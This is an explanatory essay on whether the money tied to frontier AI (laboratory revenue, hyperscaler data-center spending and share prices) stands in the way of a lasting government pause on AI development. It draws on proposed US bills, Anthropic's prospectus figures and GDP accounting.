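# AI revenue, capital spending and market exposure as obstacles to a lasting slowdown

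## What a lasting slowdown would be, and why money might prevent it

A slowdown in artificial intelligence (AI) is any deliberate reduction in the pace at which companies develop the most capable AI models. A lasting pause is a binding limit on that development that holds for several years and survives a change of government. The United States has no such limit, though members of Congress have proposed some. Many people who would welcome one doubt it could ever happen, because so much money now depends on AI continuing to advance.

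The companies at issue are the frontier laboratories, which train the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model for users. Both take place in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips. The largest owners of data centers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, are called hyperscalers. Free Systems' June 2026 newsletter essay *AI's TACO Trade* cites estimates that these four would spend about $635 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $383 billion in 2025 and $80 billion in 2019. Such spending on long-lived assets is called capital expenditure, or capex.

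Calls for a pause predate most of this spending. In March 2023, more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes the letter in its findings. It also cites the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, as saying in 2026 that they would favor slowing down if others did the same.

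### Four measures that share a name

"Pause" can mean at least four different measures, and each would take money from a different place.

A cap on frontier training forbids laboratories to build models above a certain size but lets them keep selling existing ones. It reduces the value that investors place on future models and leaves present sales largely unaffected. The main American proposal of this kind is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced on September 23, 2026. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also temporarily stop work on "advanced" AI, which according to Teknófilo's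 *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* means any model whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that would change yearly. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such a model except to remove dangerous capabilities or disable it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* points out that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. A laboratory might therefore go on selling a large model that it could no longer improve.

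A halt to new releases lets laboratories keep training but keeps the results from customers. It cuts the sales that a laboratory expected from its next model, but not the cost of making it. The Sanders and Casar bill includes this measure too, since it would block the launch of unreleased advanced models. The nearest real case came on June 12, 2026, when the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring access by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The suspended models were already on the market, but the commercial effect is similar to that of a halt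 to new releases, because customers fall back on the previous generation.

A halt to data-center construction reduces yearly capital spending, and with it the income of chipmakers, builders and suppliers of power equipment. Sanders's Moratorium Act, introduced in March 2026, would impose such a halt. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with very dense or liquid-cooled equipment. Construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed", so work on half-built sites would also stop. In NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*, the banker Praveen Agrawal argues that capacity already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028. That is a fair point about curbs on new projects alone, but it would not hold under the Moratorium Act.

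A halt to AI services would also stop inference, cutting the revenue that laboratories earn today and hurting every firm that relies on their models. Neither of Sanders's bills goes that far. *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the consultancy's forecast that a retreat in AI investment would slow American growth without causing a recession, provided that demand for AI services stays firm. A construction halt could leave that condition intact, but a service halt would break it by definition. The difference in economic cost could therefore be large, which makes an estimate for switching AI off a poor guide to the cost of a training cap.

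### Imposing a pause and keeping it

A government can impose a halt very quickly, but the June restrictions on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and it took effect at once. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and customers had both models back on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

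Keeping a pause in place for years is harder. The costs accumulate while the danger that justified it may begin to seem remote, and a new government may not share its predecessor's reasons. The two Sanders bills handle this differently. Under the Moratorium Act, construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws meeting a long list of conditions, including federal review of AI products before release and protection of consumers from higher electricity bills. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, so the halt would continue if Congress did nothing.

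The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no fixed end date either, but it would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had approved safety rules. Its length would therefore depend largely on who ran the department. A president could end the pause early by filling the posts quickly and approving loose rules, or prolong it by leaving the posts empty. A later Congress could also repeal either law, so neither bill would by itself guarantee a lasting pause.

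### Flows and stocks

The amounts of money in this argument are either flows or stocks, which people often add together but should not. A flow is an amount per period, such as a laboratory's revenue or a hyperscaler's yearly capex. A stock, in the economist's sense, is an amount at a given moment, such as a company's debt or the market value of its shares.

AI supports the American economy through share prices and corporate investment. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, distinguishes between the two because people who credit AI with keeping the country out of recession could mean either. Rising share prices make households richer, and households spend part of the gain, which economists call the wealth effect. Companies also spend directly on buildings, equipment and intellectual property.

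A pause would affect these at different speeds. Capex would fall over months or years as projects stopped, while share prices would fall as soon as investors expected the pause, even if no law had passed. The sums can also differ greatly. In a single week of November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index heavy in technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion in market value, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust*. That is over six times what the four hyperscalers expected to spend on AI infrastructure in the whole year. But each dollar cut from capex is a dollar less revenue for suppliers, whereas households cut their spending by only a fraction of what they lose on paper. Borrowers would still owe the same debt if their revenue fell.

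### The argument from scale

The case that money rules out a lasting pause runs in four steps:

1. AI supports economic growth and household wealth.
2. A pause would cut both.
3. Voters and investors would punish whoever imposed it.
4. So no government would impose a pause, or keep one.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who stepped down in March 2026 as President Trump's top adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, put the argument most bluntly. He wrote on X on May 3 that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (Bove, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*). He added that AI had supplied 75% of growth in gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter, a share that economists dispute.

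Sacks's statement is too strong even on his own figure. The economy was growing at about 2% a year, so losing three-quarters of that growth would leave roughly 0.5%. That would be a serious and politically dangerous slowdown, but not a halt. Sacks also conflated progress with spending. His percentage measures investment, and a training cap would stop progress without directly forbidding anybody to build a data center or sell a subscription.

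Free Systems offers a reasonable reply on his behalf. Companies are building data centers because they expect demand for AI output to keep growing, and better models drive much of that growth. OpenAI describes its own business as a flywheel in which computing power yields stronger models, stronger models bring in customers, and revenue from those customers pays for more computing power. If that is right, a cap on training would eventually deprive data center construction of funding, even though the cap left construction legal. One of the main cruxes is therefore the factual question of how much revenue depends on new models.

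Whether a pause would cut growth badly depends on which measure a government chose and where AI investment now goes. In a discussion of a possible AI bust with Paul Krugman and Jared Bernstein on November 12, 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that imports make up about 75% of data-center investment. Krugman concluded that Taiwan and Korea would bear most of a fall in spending, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*. All three thought that the main damage to the United States would come through share prices, but Furman observed that stock-market busts alone have rarely caused recessions.

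Bayesian Investor's 2026 post *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* considers a scenario in which an international agency enforces drastic limits on AI development for two years from the start of 2028. It predicts interest rates of roughly 7% in 2029 with the pause and 11% without any AI regulation. These are one investor's guesses, and they depend on his expectation of very fast growth. But they show that a pause could have financial benefits as well as costs, since lower interest rates help borrowers.

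Voters and investors may want opposite things, though the argument treats them as one force. NDTV cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents said that technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society, and 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters gave the Democrats a sweeping victory. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, then fell 4.4% in one day and the Nasdaq 5.5%, as investors worried about closer scrutiny of data centers and slower development. The election was not a mandate for a pause, though. Free Systems noted in June that AI was far from the top issue in Americans' minds, and no voter has yet lived through a recession caused by a pause. Sacks, who had anticipated the polls, wrote that AI might be unpopular but economic growth is not.

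The conclusion about governments follows only if fear of economic punishment outweighs every other motive, and in June it did not. An administration committed to fast AI development took a leading laboratory's most capable product off the market, citing national security. Share prices barely reacted. Free Systems argues that investors held on to their shares because they expected Trump to reverse course, which traders call the TACO trade ("Trump Always Chickens Out"). By mid-June, traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, put the chance of Fable's return by July 10 at about 74%. The essay concedes that the market's reaction was not a clean test, because news of a deal between the United States and Iran was lifting all shares at the time.

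If this explanation is correct, a lasting pause would be hard to keep. The June halt cost investors little because nobody believed it would last, and a pause they did believe in would bring the losses that June's did not. Free Systems expects Democrats to face the same difficulty, because they want regulation but fear being blamed for a crash.

The fate of the bills so far does little to show whether money is the obstacle. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. It was still in committee after the elections, and Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Money is one possible reason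 for the delay. Another is Trump's belief that the United States must beat China to the technology, which would be an obstacle even if AI earned nothing.

### What a bust might change

If the size of AI wealth protects the industry from a pause, a collapse of that wealth might remove the protection. In November 2026, people from Silicon Valley to the White House were asking what would happen to the economy if the boom ended, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026). The Journal said the economy would take a painful hit, though economists and business leaders still debate how large it would be.

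A pause would do less economic damage after an investment bust, meaning a sharp and sustained fall in AI share prices and in funding for AI construction. Investors would already have taken their losses, and there would be fewer building sites to close. But a government in a downturn may want above all to revive the industry. *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go*, by Romm, Ember and Smith, describes how Trump tried to do so that month by pressing for the return of Nvidia's departed chief executive. New limits on AI would then look like a second blow to a weak economy. The bust itself would not be a pause, however much it slowed the laboratories, because no rule would hold them back once investors were willing to fund them again.

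## Laboratory revenue, and how much of it depends on new models

The fullest public evidence on what new models earn comes from Anthropic's prospectus (Form S-1), a filing American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic published it on October 26, 2026, and filed amended versions with later figures in November.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports another $16.96 billion in the third quarter, more than three times the company's revenue for all of 2025. US securities rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited figures for part of a year, so the figures through 2025 are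 audited and the 2026 figures are the company's own.

The press more often quotes Anthropic's run rate, which scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year. It stood at about $81 billion on October 31. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13, then adds a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. One strong month can therefore raise the figure substantially, and nobody outside the company has verified it. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives only about $68 billion. The run rate can also include money from customers whom Anthropic later expels for breaking its rules. According to Murthy Grandhi, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, such customers supplied 5–7% of revenue between January and September, even though Anthropic cut them off in August.

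The figures for OpenAI are much less reliable, because its prospectus is still confidential. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* reports that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the run rate at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Later figures have no named source. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes the third-quarter figure to one anonymous person, and OpenAI declined to comment. Reports in September of a run rate near $70 billion were wrong, and the corrected figure is about $50 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* traces the error to investors who added 70% growth, which OpenAI had mentioned to them, to an August estimate of $40 billion.

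The two companies' revenues also cannot be compared directly, because they have counted them differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's Claude models through their own cloud services, bill the customer and keep a fee. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Anthropic records the fees as a marketing expense, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A company that counted only what it received after fees would report lower revenue for the same sales.

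### Why 80% is not the share at risk

Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to Grandhi's summary of the prospectus. This does not necessarily mean that a cap on training would eliminate four-fifths of the company's revenue within half a year.

That would be a poor forecast if every laboratory stopped at once. Customers move to the newest model because it exists, but the old one usually still works as well as before. Most of the phones a manufacturer sells in a year are also recent designs, but people would keep buying phones if the whole industry stopped designing new ones. Anthropic's customers also have a financial reason to move, because Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to the company in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute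 goes to R&D*. A business that switched to Opus 5.5 in September adds to the 80%, but it might well have kept paying for Opus 5 if nothing better had appeared.

Revenue depends on new models only if older models could not have brought it in. Some of this revenue is business won from rivals, which would largely stay with its current laboratory if all the laboratories stopped training new models together. The rest comes from work that no earlier model could do. Grandhi credits much of the growth in spending to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as AI agents take on longer and more complex jobs. Under a training cap, agents could continue doing the jobs they can already do, but they could not move on to the next set. The cap would therefore reduce the industry's future growth much more than its present income.

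Some growth might continue even with frozen models. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that a group of customers that spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier was spending about $900 by September 2026. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. Anthropic released several models during that year, so these figures combine the effect of better models with the effect of companies learning to use AI at all. Only the second effect could continue under a cap, and the two can't be separated using the prospectus.

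The autumn of 2026 provides a rough test. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of the slowdown to relative model quality, saying that users disliked Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, and its run rate rose by about 14% in October. The timing suggests that a good release can raise revenue quickly, but this is only one month of data, and other factors also affected revenue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) also points to cheaper models, many of them Chinese. Anthropic had just expelled its rule-breaking customers, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand is nearing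 saturation. Even if thezvi is right, the episode mainly concerns Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, and a pause by all of them would leave that position roughly unchanged.

### When only one laboratory stops

If one company paused alone, its models would stand still while its rivals' improved, and little would keep its customers from leaving. Usage fees, which fall as soon as a customer sends less work, made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. That share would be a much better warning of lost revenue in this case than if its rivals had paused too. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers brought in roughly a quarter of revenue over the first nine months, and that many customers can cut or cancel their spending at any time. Customers who buy Claude through a cloud service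 could often find a competing model in the same catalog.

Some customers already want to leave. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, called Anthropic "extremely expensive" and said Microsoft wanted to reduce and ultimately eliminate what it pays the company. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would also take some of the business. Grandhi sees them narrowing the gap with the leading closed models and pushing prices down.

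Anthropic's public position fits these incentives. In June it wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. As thezvi reads its prospectus, the company says that it will not slow down on its own and that it would lose to its rivals without AI that speeds up its own research. A company selling shares benefits from making that argument, but Anthropic's customer contracts make the risk believable.

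A cap imposed by the United States alone would fall between these cases. American laboratories would stop together, so none could take business from another by releasing a better model, but foreign developers could keep improving theirs. The American laboratories might lose little revenue at first, because their frozen models would still be ahead of most alternatives, but the loss would grow as foreign open-weight models caught up. After several years they might be as exposed as a single company that had paused alone. To protect their revenue throughout a lasting pause, the US government would need either an agreement that included China or some way to stop American businesses from using foreign models.

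### Anthropic's accounts without training

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 allow a rough calculation of how it would have fared if every laboratory had stopped training at the beginning of the year and it had gone on selling the models it had. The calculation should start from the operating loss, which leaves out financing charges. That loss was $693 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from convertible notes and similar instruments, whose recorded cost rises with the company's valuation.

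Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in those six months. According to Tom's Hardware, only $2.38 billion of that went to serving paying customers. The first column of the table gives the reported results, with the remaining costs grouped together. The second removes all computing costs except those of serving paying customers and leaves revenue unchanged. The third shows how far revenue could then fall before the profit disappeared.

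| First half of 2026, $ billion | As reported | Other computing removed | Revenue also 42% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 | 16.29 | 9.42 |
| Computing to serve customers | 2.38 | 2.38 | 1.38 |
| Other computing | 6.57 | 0 | 0 |
| All other costs | 8.03 | 8.03 | 8.03 |
| Operating result | −0.69 | 5.87 | about 0 |

Without its other computing, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $5.9 billion instead of a loss of $0.7 billion. Each dollar of revenue costs about 15 cents in computing to serve, so losing a dollar of revenue would reduce profit by 85 cents. Anthropic could therefore lose $6.9 billion of revenue ($5.87 billion divided by 0.85), or about 42%, before that profit fell to zero. The remaining $9.4 billion would still be twice its revenue for all of 2025.

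The 42% depends on what Anthropic could cut. Tom's Hardware estimates that up to $640 million of the other computing went to people who use Claude for free. If Anthropic kept serving them, perhaps in the hope that some would later pay, the 42% would fall to about 38%. Anthropic also runs Claude for its own staff, partly to write code, and would probably want to continue. But the fees it pays to cloud companies fall when its sales do. If those fees and its marketing budget shrank in proportion to revenue, Anthropic could lose about 55% of its revenue before it stopped making a profit.

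The third-quarter figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Financial Express's figures for Anthropic's computing costs over nine months imply about $9.8 billion for that quarter alone. If the cost of serving customers took the same share of revenue as before, profit before other computing costs would have been about $6.8 billion. But Anthropic spent heavily that quarter on short-term capacity, which is more expensive. If it bought that capacity to serve customers, serving them cost more and the profit would be smaller. Revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.72 in the third, so the first-half figures may make the business look stronger than it is.

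Nobody can repeat the exercise for OpenAI until it publishes comparable accounts. Its business also depends more visibly on consumers, and it has begun to sell advertising, so its customers might react differently if its models stopped improving.

### What breaks the example

Anthropic could not simply stop paying for computing it no longer needed, because it buys capacity well in advance and many of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the machines. In Tom's Hardware's summary of the largest contracts, the grounds for leaving are mostly failures by the supplier, such as late delivery or a serious breach, and do not include a legal ban on training. Since running Claude for customers would remain legal, Anthropic would probably struggle to argue that the ban excused it from paying. If it saved nothing on computing, it would make the original loss instead of the $5.9 billion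 profit, even with no fall in revenue.

Anthropic could, however, use some of the training machines to serve customers, who the company says have consistently wanted more computing than it could supply. In the first half of 2026, each dollar spent on serving customers brought in almost seven dollars of revenue, so moving even a small part of the training capacity could cover the loss. That might deal with the machines Anthropic already had, but future deliveries are a harder problem. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic could try to rent out the surplus, but under a general cap the other laboratories would also have machines to spare.

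Early in 2026, when no training cap was expected, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if revenue grew fivefold in a year when the company had planned for tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". A cap could cause that kind of shortfall. Its effect on a laboratory would depend heavily on how much capacity the laboratory had already ordered and whether governments helped it cancel those orders.

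Another weakness of the example is that the 42% assumes Anthropic loses customers and saves the cost of serving them. If it kept the customers but had to charge them less, it would save nothing on computing, and a price cut of about 36% would wipe out the profit. (The cut would have to be somewhat larger because fees to cloud companies would also fall.) Cuts of that size are plausible, because OpenAI has already reduced its prices aggressively and a cap on the largest models would let developers who are behind keep improving until they reached it. Customers could then choose among several similar models and would have little reason to pay extra for one. Serving costs are 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so competitors could cut prices a lot and still cover them.

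Lower prices can also increase usage. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, according to Buntz, which suggests that some companies would use AI more if it cost less. It is unknown whether the extra volume would make up for the lower price. New models have so far made price cuts easier, since Anthropic says it lowered the cost of using Opus 5.5 through greater efficiency as well as price, while preserving its margins. Under a cap, engineers could still improve the software that runs existing models, but they could not replace a costly model with a more efficient successor of the same size, so more of each price cut would come out of profit.

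A training cap might leave Anthropic able to pay its staff but reduce its market value by somewhere between 40% and 75%. The price range for its share sale valued it at roughly $0.9–1 trillion by Ehsan's basic count of its shares. Pre-tax profit in the example is about $11.7 billion a year, so buyers would be paying around 80 times that profit for a company that could no longer train better models. At 20 times, it would be worth about $235 billion. The stronger third-quarter estimate would raise that to about $540 billion, still far below the share-sale valuation.

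### What customers would defend

More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the year to September, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic moves toward historic IPO as revenue reaches $16.3B*. In the third quarter, over half of the customers bringing in that much used both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of its finished applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. A business that has built Claude into its software and daily work would have a strong reason to oppose any measure that switched it off.

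Anthropic is an extreme example of such dependence. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Since April, its internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, had been worth more than its monthly payroll excluding share-based pay. Those prices are several times the cost of the computing, so the comparison overstates what Anthropic spends. But an engineering department that works this way would be in serious trouble if it suddenly lost access to Claude.

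This is demand for continued access, which a training cap would not take away, because existing models would keep doing the same work. Customers may want better models too, but part of the reason is competition. A bank wants the newest model because another bank might have it, and that reason would disappear if nobody could get a newer one. Large customers also limit what they will pay. Uber now caps AI spending at $1,500 per employee per month, and one of its senior executives questioned whether heavier use was producing features that customers valued. Walmart has introduced caps too. These companies might welcome cheaper AI more than smarter AI, although new models, such as Opus 5.5, have been one way of making it cheaper.

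Over a pause of several years, going without improvements would become more like losing access. The Sanders and Casar bill would prohibit even routine fine-tuning of advanced models. A programming model that nobody could update would gradually fall behind the software its customers use, though it could look up newer documentation as it worked. Customers would probably accept a cap more readily if it let laboratories update old models without making them more capable. Such a cap would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to distinguish updates from improvements.

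## Data-center spending and its share of economic growth

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together reportedly took in about $27 billion. That quarter, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital spending, mostly on data centers and their equipment. A pause that interrupted this spending would affect far more money than one that only reduced AI labs' sales. The loss to the American economy is harder to estimate because much of the money goes abroad.

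### What the hyperscalers spend

The companies' own results support the $210 billion total. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that their combined spending was 84% higher than a year earlier. Microsoft had planned to spend about $50 billion, but some outside suppliers delivered capacity late, according to udn's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

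The four companies expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January.

Not all of this is for AI, and Amazon's part is the hardest to interpret. Its forecast of $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025, includes robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Fitzgerald attributes only $51.1 billion of Amazon's third-quarter spending to its cloud business. He also counts equipment acquired through finance leases, whereas the company's forecast covers only cash spending. But Amazon (2026) reported that its yearly purchases of property and equipment had risen by $94.8 billion, primarily because of AI.

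The four companies will probably spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to forecasts in NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. Alphabet has said only that it expects its capex to "increase significantly", and Amazon only that it expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald also thinks $1 trillion is likely unless the industry seriously slows its own pace.

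The 2026 total equals about 2.2% of US GDP, which is roughly $33 trillion based on figures in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), by James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING. The four companies' building programs may account for a different share of American output. The total includes construction in other countries and equipment, much of it bought from Asia, but excludes the construction costs of data centers that the companies lease from other firms.

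### How a data center enters GDP

GDP is the value of everything that a country produces in a given period. Statisticians usually calculate it by adding up what people, companies and governments spend:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

A new data center and the servers inside it count as investment in GDP. Investment and the other spending categories include imports, which are not domestic production, because nobody can work out the domestic content of every item sold. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American figures, therefore has to subtract imports at the end, as the economics blog MishTalk explains.

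Suppose a company spends $100 on a data center in Texas. It pays $60 for servers from Taiwan and $40 to American builders, electricians and makers of power equipment. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $60, so US GDP rises by $40. The servers leave US GDP unchanged. If the company cancels the project, the United States loses $40 of production and Taiwan loses $60.

The $60 is a reasonable assumption, though the true share varies a lot from quarter to quarter. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three US Federal Reserve economists, estimates AI's contribution to growth before and after imports, and Axios reports the results in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related investment added 0.75 percentage points to growth and imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, investment added about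 1.18 points and imports subtracted 0.45, leaving 0.73. Over the two quarters, imports cancelled 55% of the gross contribution. These figures include software, which companies mostly produce in the US, so the import share for data centers alone should be higher. Furman estimated it at about 75%, which would reduce the $40 in the example to $25.

### Why growth suffers before spending falls

GDP growth depends on the change in spending, so even a very high level of investment adds nothing to growth if it is the same as the year before. Apart from a small correction for compounding, Soto and colleagues calculate each category's contribution like this:

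contribution to growth ≈ share of GDP in the previous quarter × annualized growth rate of the category

A small category can therefore grow very fast without mattering much. Bivens gives an example in EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* Data-center construction had grown by about 40% in a year, but it made up only 0.1% of GDP, so it added just 0.04 points. (Servers, which cost much more than the buildings, fall into another category.)

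The table applies the same reasoning to the hyperscalers in 2027. It starts from $730 billion in 2026, still assumes that 40% of the money pays for American production, and counts all the spending as if it took place in the United States.

| Capex in 2027 | Change from 2026 | Change in US production | Direct effect on GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | +$270 billion | +$108 billion | +0.3 points |
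| $730 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $365 billion | −$365 billion | −$146 billion | −0.4 points |
| 0 | −$730 billion | −$292 billion | −0.9 points |

If capex stayed at its 2026 level, economic growth would lose the 0.3 points that forecasters expect rising capex to add, even though all the construction crews could keep working. If capex stopped, growth would be about 1.2 points lower than under the trillion-dollar forecast. Neither figure includes other companies' investment or the spending that workers would cut after losing their jobs.

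A fall in capex also reduces growth only while capex is falling. If capex dropped to half its old level in 2027 and stayed there, the drop would subtract 0.4 points from growth that year and nothing in 2028. The country would still be poorer than if the boom had continued, but its growth rate could recover. In a pause of several years, most of the direct damage to growth would therefore come near the beginning, when opponents would also find it easiest to blame the pause.

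### Why the estimates of AI's share disagree

In February 2026, Ovide (2026) reported in *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* that some economists credited AI with half or more of US growth in 2025, while others thought its effect was minimal. Estimates for 2026 vary just as widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Period | Spending counted | Imports subtracted? | Share of growth |
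|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Systems | First quarter of 2026 | Information-processing equipment, software, research and development | No | 93% |
| Sacks | First quarter of 2026 | Investment, categories unclear | Unclear | 75% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, computers, data centers, power facilities | No / Yes | 56% / 35% |
| Bloomberg Economics, in NDTV | Year to about September 2026 | "AI-related investments" | Unclear | About 50% |
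| Knightley, broad | Year to second quarter of 2026 | All information-processing equipment, software, data centers | No | 50% |
| Knightley, narrow | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers and software | No / Yes | 44% / 36% |

The 93% figure is so high partly because of when Free Systems calculated it. It divides a contribution of 1.49 points by growth of 1.6%. BEA first reported growth of 2.0% for that quarter, lowered it to 1.6% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026*, and later raised it to 2.1%. AI's share falls to 71% if its contribution stays the same and growth is 2.1%. Sacks may have used nearly the same contribution, since 1.49 points is about 75% of the 2.0% estimate current when he wrote on May 3.

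The choice of categories also affects the estimate. Research and development includes work on new drugs, and information-processing equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Soto and colleagues leave out both broad categories and instead count computers, software, data centers and power facilities, which lowers the gross contribution from 1.49 points to 1.18. Their categories still include ordinary office computers and power equipment unrelated to AI, and they leave out communications equipment, some of which goes into data centers. BEA has no separate line for AI, so every estimate involves guesses about which spending to count.

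Once the categories are reasonably narrow, subtracting imports makes the largest difference. It reduces the Federal Reserve economists' figure for the first quarter from 56% to 35%. For the first three quarters of 2025, CRE Daily's *Consumer Spending Drives Growth in 2025* reports a share of 20–25% after subtracting imports, about half the unadjusted estimate. Bloomberg's figure of one half is close to Knightley's broad estimate before imports are subtracted. This suggests that Bloomberg did not subtract them either, though it may have used other categories.

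AI's share of growth can look absurdly large in a quarter when the economy barely grew. AI added 0.14 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025, which would be 10% of growth using Bivens's figure of 1.4%. But revised data in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) put growth in that quarter at 0.2%, which would raise AI's share to 70% even though AI had not become more important. Percentage points are a better guide than shares, and a full year is better than a quarter.

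Knightley's estimate after subtracting imports is the most useful of these for judging a pause, because it covers a year and uses fairly narrow categories. He suspects it is still slightly too high and settles on about a third of growth. If the economy grows at roughly 2% a year, AI investment adds about 0.7 percentage points and everything else adds 1.3.

Even 0.7 points probably overstates what a pause would remove, since companies were buying computers and software long before ChatGPT. Bivens found that the AI-related categories added about 0.4 points a year on average between 2007 and 2019, and 0.76 in the first half of 2025. He therefore attributes only the extra 0.35 or so to the AI boom, before subtracting imports. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly counts only computer spending above the earlier trend when it measures data-center investment. The boom has grown much bigger since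 Bivens's figures, but the adjustment is still needed.

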